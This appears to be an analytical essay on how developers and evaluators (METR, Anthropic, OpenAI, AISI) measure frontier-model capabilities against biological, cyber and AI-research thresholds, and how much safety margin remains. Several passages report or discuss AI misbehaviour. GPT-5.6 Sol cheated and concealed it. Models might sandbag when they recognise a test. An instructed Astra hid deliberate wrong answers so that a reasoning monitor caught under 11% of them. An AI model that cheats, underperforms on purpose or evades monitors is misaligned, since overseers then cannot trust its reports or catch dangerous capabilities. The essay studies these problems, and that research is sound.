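The weapons laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, shows how much the argument had weakened. In the following table, margin and uncertainty are both in doublings. The calculations use the illustrative 40-hour limit and leave out uncertainty in that limit.

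| Model | 50% horizon | Top of 95% interval | Margin M | Uncertainty U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 5 h 50 min | 3.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 66 h | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 h | 40 h | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without cheating runs | 71 h | 11,400 h | None | 7.3 | – |

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That is a reasonable inference about Sol's relative ability, but concluding that Sol was safe also requires knowing that the best existing models were safely below the limit, which METR's tests could no longer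 establish. Each model in a series could be only slightly better than the last, and the series could still cross the limit.

METR also found some reassurance in how visible Sol's misbehaviour was. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI reported to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. An outside evaluator with access only to the finished model cannot tell whether it is well behaved or hiding its misbehaviour, so METR argued that checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

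### Measuring the acceleration of research

With the horizon near the end of its useful range, METR began to examine more directly how much AI was speeding up research. It had already seen how hard this was to judge from opinion. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

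In September, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly, according to its summary (METR, 2026). It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

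From mid-August to late October, METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

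Anthropic had its own threshold for this danger, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which leaves no margin. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

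The answer may depend on how much of the speed-up AI caused. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was about 80%, which would put AI's contribution at roughly 1.8 times the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot properly check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the results. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

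Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, this exceeds the tenfold speed-up that METR used in 2025 to define research automation. But the figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's trial had shown that programmers can believe AI is helping when it is slowing them down. The measured pace of progress had only doubled, although the baseline was a period when researchers were already using AI.

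Evidence from OpenAI supports METR's earlier assumption that tests overstate what models can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. This implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours in OpenAI's own work, less than a quarter of the 16 hours that Claude Mythos Preview had reached in METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

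If so, models are further below any limit on independent work, but the Anthropic study raises doubts about whether that was the right limit. According to The Indian Express, human researchers still controlled the process, and much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. Research at Anthropic appears to have doubled in pace without a model that could replace the researchers. This does not show that METR's 2025 argument was wrong about GPT-5, because that argument was about a tenfold speed-up, but it suggests that the time horizon was a poor guide to smaller accelerations that could still leave people less time to make each new model safe.

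On 20 November, METR released a new set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Performance on some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful.

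## Anthropic's biological thresholds for Claude

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not show that the model was too weak to help an amateur make a biological weapon. It therefore gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards than it had given any earlier model. Anthropic had a numerical limit derived from an analysis of risk, whereas METR set its limit for GPT-5 by judgement. Opus 4 scored on the safe side of Anthropic's limit, but the margin was too small to rely on.

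Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 was for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic concentrated on the biological weapons that could do the most damage, such as those that might start a pandemic.

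### A limit stated as uplift

In its system card for Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic stated the limit in terms of uplift, or how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it. According to the company's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

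These ratios depend on assumptions about how much harm would happen anyway. In the formula for expected harm, an uplift of u multiplies the chance of success q by u. If the number of attempts N and the harm per success h stay the same, then

Added harm = (u − 1) × N × q × h

An uplift of 2.8 therefore adds 1.8 times the harm expected without the model. That could be a small or a very large amount, so anyone who calls it acceptable is making a judgement about the baseline harm. Anthropic published the two ratios without the calculation behind them.

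The company had used the same figures a few months earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that model's system card, Anthropic explained that the figures described uplift in a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words). It had no such trial, so it applied similar ratios to a written exercise. It considered this conservative because a model may improve a plan much more than it improves anyone's ability to carry it out.

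### The planning trial

For the written exercise, Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table comparing seven developers, lists this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

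| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time as Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 was also below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for those protections.

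A rough calculation supports that judgement. It assumes that the ±13 points are the standard deviation between participants and that each group had nine members. A 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift then runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, and there is roughly a 30% chance that the true uplift was above 2.8. If U is two standard errors, the weapons laboratories' ratio M/U is about 0.3. Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group to make the margin as large as U. If the ±13 points are instead the uncertainty in the averages, the interval is even wider.

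The result was also sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score for the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of exactly 2.8.

Changes in grading could have an even larger effect. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure was 1.53 under an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. This was a drop of more than a quarter for the same model, whereas Opus 4 was only about 10% from the limit. Anthropic kept the limits at 2.8 and 5.

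The upper figure could not work as a limit in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even an average score of 100% would be an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which seems to correspond to the 80% average score it had set as a sign of ASL-3 capability in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this trial, an average of 80% would be an uplift of 3.2.

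Other tests gave mixed results. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 capability. On a second it scored 0.72, in the range that called for further evaluation. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the threshold of 27 and one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Specialists from Deloitte who questioned the model for three days found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

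### Deciding without a verdict

Anthropic could make a decision based on a thin margin because it had settled in advance how to respond to one. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires the higher level of protection if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Doubt about Opus 4 therefore counted in favour of more protection, whereas Thiokol's engineers had needed proof of danger to stop Challenger's launch.

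It also helped that the protections were nearly ready. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3, and it had already begun to prepare. Anthropic could therefore release Opus 4 with filters to block dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft of the model, while keeping most of the benefits. It did not have to know whether the true uplift was 2 or 3.5, and it could remove the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

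Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it is difficult to set a precise target for how good its protections must be, because the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It settled on a largely qualitative standard, which was to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a biological weapon and put significant obstacles in their path. It acknowledged that others might read its policy as demanding more.

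This is hard to reconcile with the limits of 2.8 and 5, which came from a threat analysis, and with Anthropic's statement that its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model. The two positions are compatible if the model was good enough to estimate roughly where the danger starts, but not how much remains after safeguards. In that case, 2.8 is a rough figure, and the M/U of 0.3 calculated above is too favourable because it treats 2.8 as exact.

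### From written plans to laboratory work

A person with an excellent plan may still be unable to carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial from 2024 in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. But the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed.

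*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported a much larger trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The instructions stated the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety filters.

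The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only nine successes, too few to tell whether access to a model halved a novice's chances or doubled them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model. It gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the language models helped at all. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and it succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

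Hong and colleagues' experiment is closer than the planning trial to the real-world trial for which Anthropic had derived its ratios, although they were not testing Anthropic's threshold. The top of their interval is just below 2.8, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not take novices past Anthropic's lower figure in the laboratory. Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 may therefore have been unnecessary, but the company could not have known this when it released the model, a month before the experiment began.

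The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's limit applied to total uplift, while the estimate of 1.42 is for a single task. Small gains can compound, so a model that multiplied a person's chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, as the estimate for its whole core sequence was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). But it left out the earlier and later stages of an attack, such as planning it and evading the police.

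The result is much harder to extend to later models. Participants struggled most to get help with a task that required detailed design work, because the models often gave wrong answers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and those with access to the models lost some confidence in them over the weeks. A better model might not give those wrong answers, and people may also become better at using models.

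By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released three newer versions of Opus. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on a test of practical virology knowledge. Human experts average about 22%, Opus 4 scored about 35%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 52%. The laboratory trial shows that a model can score high on tests without giving much practical help, so the higher scores do not establish that newer models give novices more uplift. But they are a good reason not to apply the trial's upper bound of 2.62 to newer models.

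### CB-1, CB-2 and the rewritten policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the previous report's conclusions.

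The policy still has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is close to the old ASL-3 threshold, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known types of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 concerns new types of weapon. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

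Anterola and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier versions, the April 2026 version of the policy does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic must instead make a compelling argument that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. Such an argument can include evidence that no single test captures, and it avoids relying on a fixed ratio such as 2.8, which can look more precise than the evidence behind it. But outsiders can no longer compare a test result with a number that Anthropic chose beforehand.

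The wording of the thresholds has also caused trouble. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. On CB-2, Anthropic said that "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons if the language was taken literally. It thought this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2.

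Anthropic may well be right that the wording was too broad. Helping a research team search the literature faster counts as significant help, but it does not bring a pandemic much closer. Still, the company reinterpreted the limit after its models had met the literal wording, much as NASA did with its cracked turbine blades. In both cases, outsiders could no longer tell from the written rule how much margin was left.

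Anterola and colleagues report that in a separate series of trials with experts, Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below a limit of 2 it had registered in advance. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall might be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and underperformed.

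Later findings were mostly classifications and comparisons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic assumed that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and judged that its chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of Mythos 5. It therefore gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

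Like METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, these relative judgements are reassuring only if the older models were safe enough. The range between the two thresholds is also wide. Opus 4 in 2025 and Opus 5 in 2026 both fall within it and run under ASL-3, so their classification would be the same whether the risk had stayed constant or grown tenfold.

When Anthropic does rate the amount of risk, it uses words rather than numbers. It described catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview as low, and the risk that Opus 5 would act against its developers' intentions as very low. A reader could take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic's staff may not agree on a figure either, since the company has said they debate how large the biological risk is and even whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

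These ratings rest on the opinions of few people. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's findings for Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that some of the most important evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three judging the model's help with chemical weapons. If each expert independently had a 30% chance of noticing that a model can give dangerous help, a panel of three would miss it 34% of the time, and a panel of ten would miss it 3% of the time. The review also criticises the lack of an independent assessment of Anthropic's claims about CB-2.

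### Estimating the probability of an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to convert test results into a probability. He considered only epidemics that an individual or a very small group starts with an engineered virus. His model begins with the number of people worldwide at various levels of training. He then estimates what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many of the rest would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

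For the case with AI, Righetti assumed that models had passed two thresholds. In a randomised trial, they would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. They would also help people write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. With no new safeguards, his estimates changed as follows:

| | Without AI | With AI past both thresholds |
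|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets show 90% intervals. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. One reason is that most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti thought them less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. An uplift ratio cannot capture this because it does not measure who is helped or how many of them want to cause harm.

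Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. Their agreement with Righetti's analysis is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation because they had read the analysis before giving their figures. The agreement between the two methods at Catawba was not independent either.

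The laboratory trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, offers a rough check on his first threshold. The group with language models completed the core sequence 1.4 percentage points less often than the group without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher, which excludes an increase of 10 points. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached that threshold, to the extent that the trial's tasks resemble making influenza.

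Righetti's baseline also helps show what Anthropic's ratios could mean in deaths. If everyone's chance of success rose by a factor of 2.8, expected deaths from this one kind of attack would rise by 1.8 × 2,000, or 3,600 a year. Across his interval for the baseline, the same ratio would produce an increase of anywhere from about 260 to 63,000 deaths a year. A company could reasonably weigh an increase at the bottom of that range against the medical benefits of AI, but one at the top would be very hard to justify.

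Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) relied more directly on forecasters in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study associated with the Forecasting Research Institute that covered both the risk from language models and how much safeguards could reduce it. Forecasts like these can supply figures that no experiment provides, such as how many people will attempt an attack, but nobody can yet check them against a record of AI-enabled epidemics.

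That is the main reason Anterola and colleagues declined to propose a numerical limit for biology in July 2026. They wanted a minimum standard, based on expected harm, that would apply to every developer and that outsiders could audit. They proposed one for cyber attacks, but found that in biology none of the three terms in the formula can be observed. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has seen a complete one succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each term, but there are no outcomes to test those estimates against.

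They also found no industry-accepted biological test that covers a whole attack and that models have not already mastered. The existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and improving these can raise the overall chance of success by only a limited amount. If a novice already has a 50% chance of getting the planning right, perfect advice can at most double the chance of completing the attack, provided the physical stages stay as hard as before. Anterola and colleagues warn that this protection may not last, because laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools are making some of those stages easier.

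Righetti's estimate is largely compatible with this refusal to set a number. An auditor could not use a range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths to decide whether a company had broken a rule, but a government could still use his model to choose between safeguards, because a measure that stops half of all attacks halves the expected deaths wherever the true figure falls in that range. Anterola and colleagues say a future limit would need expert estimates of uplift at each of the hard physical stages, combined in a simulation that carries their uncertainty through to the final figure. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that all developers accept.

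## OpenAI's cyber thresholds, from High to Critical

Evaluators can test cyber attacks more fully than biological ones, because they can build a network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack succeeds. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and its models went from High to Critical between February and September 2026. Both times, OpenAI began adding safeguards before it had established that a model had reached the threshold. The thresholds were much less useful for deciding who should be allowed to use the model afterwards.

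### What the two levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines both levels by what a model can do. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

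At High, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. It also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, safeguards must cover development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

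Neither level includes a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm with figures, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it describes likelihood only in words. High capabilities "significantly increase" existing risks, Critical ones present a "meaningful risk" of a new kind, and safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the danger. A group of OpenAI leaders assesses the remaining risk and advises top management, but the framework sets no maximum for that risk. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of severe harm a year and someone who would accept only 0.001% could both apply this wording in good faith.

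OpenAI's competitors do not give a figure for cyber harm either. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without quantifying it. Anthropic dropped cyber attacks from its thresholds in February 2026, although it still tests for them.

### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI anticipated that its models would reach High, the first threshold. On one set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in February 2026.

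In early August, a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra produced much stronger results. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and monitoring of all the model's actions as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical, and two days later released it as GPT-6 Astra.

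The capability thresholds worked well here. OpenAI restricted work on Astra 25 days before it decided how capable the model was, without needing to forecast how much damage attackers might do. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's ability as a reason for protection.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. After a security incident in July, it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, when new requirements were in place. Strictly, the promise applied only once a model was Critical, and by the time OpenAI declared one Critical, it had described what the safeguards must do. They must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra's most dangerous abilities, and quickly detect and contain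 harmful actions by the model itself. I think this counts as a standard, but outsiders could not use it to check whether the safeguards met it.

The verdict also took judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's security specialists gave the model two widely used targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Breaking into the operating system took it less than 12 hours.

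Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this evidence was enough. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation. A company under more commercial pressure could have decided that the same results fell short of Critical, and it would not have broken any written rule.

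### A simulated attack on a company network

The best public record of how these abilities grew comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network, or "cyber range", called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the range has about 20 machines and that AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

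In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion of the attack, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten attempts. Until then, every model had failed, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts soon afterwards. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

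The table covers attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. The last column gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result. Each non-zero end of a range is a one-sided 95% bound.

| Model | Attempts | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 to 45% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | about 11 | 0 | 0 to 45% |
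| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 to 26% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 10 | 22 | 2 | 4 to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 10 | – | 3 | 9 to 61% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 22 | 3 | 9 to 61% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | – | 6 | 30 to 85% |

### Why zero looked safer than it was

A reader of these results in March 2026 would have seen nothing but zeros, and could easily have concluded that autonomous attacks on whole networks were still some way off. But ten attempts are too few to show that. The exact calculation behind the rule of three gives

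(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.26

Opus 4.6 could therefore have had a true success rate as high as 26%. A model that succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row and an 11% chance of failing ten times. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as below 5%, but establishing that with 95% confidence would take 59 consecutive failures.

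The number of full completions is also a poor guide to how close a model is to finishing the attack, because every step has to work. Suppose each of the 32 steps had the same, independent chance of success. A model 90% reliable at each step would finish the attack 3% of the time, compared with 19% at 95% reliability and 52% at 98%. Steady progress on individual steps would therefore look like a long run of zero completions followed by a sudden jump. The average number of steps completed gave earlier warning, since Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. That average is still a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can get stuck on one.

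Anterola and colleagues would make the first full completion a trigger for stronger safeguards at every company. They argue that a line between zero and something is harder to dispute than a line at 5%, for example. They also require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't trigger the rule. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. Missing a capable model is the more dangerous error, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 60% chance of getting through ten attempts without triggering the rule.

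The token budget matters as much as the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues report that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the range by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. For models that never finished the range, this improvement can only mean that they got through more of the steps. AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens. A result of zero therefore applies only to the budget tested, and a well-funded attacker can choose a larger one. In separate AISI tests with a 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

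A score can also go out of date without a new model being announced. The newer version of Mythos Preview made six full completions, up from three. That difference alone could be luck, since two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's second range, a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the first version had never completed it.

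The cyber range overstated the danger in another respect. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) argues that useful tests now probably need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost much more, so they would probably include fewer attempts and produce wider uncertainty ranges than those in the table. Their results would also depend on how good the defenders are.

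OpenAI's approach avoided some of these errors. It regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though the model had never completed AISI's range. If OpenAI had waited for a full completion, it would have had no reason to act until GPT-5.5 in April.

Low scores may become harder to trust. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, not deciding on its own to deceive its testers. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did try to underperform covertly. Anyone claiming in the future that a model is safely below a threshold will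 have to address this problem.

### How much restriction is enough

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer has to decide how widely to release it. In April 2026, two companies made different choices. Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, but that only GPT-5.5 was generally available. Which company was right depended on how well each company's safeguards worked, who would try to get around them, and what those people would do if they succeeded. The range did not measure any of these factors. Expected-harm calculations built on the range are meant to include them, so they need evidence from other sources.

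Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but keep its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. A programme called Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders more freedom. Under ordinary access, Astra completes 2.4% of test requests to demonstrate that a software flaw can be exploited, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these demonstrations to decide what to repair first. The model is Critical in both cases, so the label doesn't reflect the nearly fortyfold difference in what customers can get from it.

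The evidence that the safeguards work is encouraging but hard to convert into an estimate of risk. In tests with prompts designed to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model fell almost fivefold. OpenAI also has further filters in case the model doesn't refuse. Four outside teams found no way around the safeguards serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found some, which the company then took steps to block, and it expects that others will always exist.

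In the formula for expected harm, these safeguards reduce q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a more capable model attracted five times as many attempts, that would cancel out the improvement in refusals, and each success might also do more harm. OpenAI could not detect this from the definition of Critical. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, provided this does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. To apply that condition, OpenAI would have to estimate the overall risk, which the thresholds otherwise let it avoid doing.

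Restricting access also hinders defenders, who use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before criminals discover them. OpenAI expected its safeguards to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted. To choose the right level of access, it would have to compare the attacks that restrictions prevent with the repairs they delay. *Path to Astra* gives no estimate of either, and OpenAI planned instead to widen access in stages.

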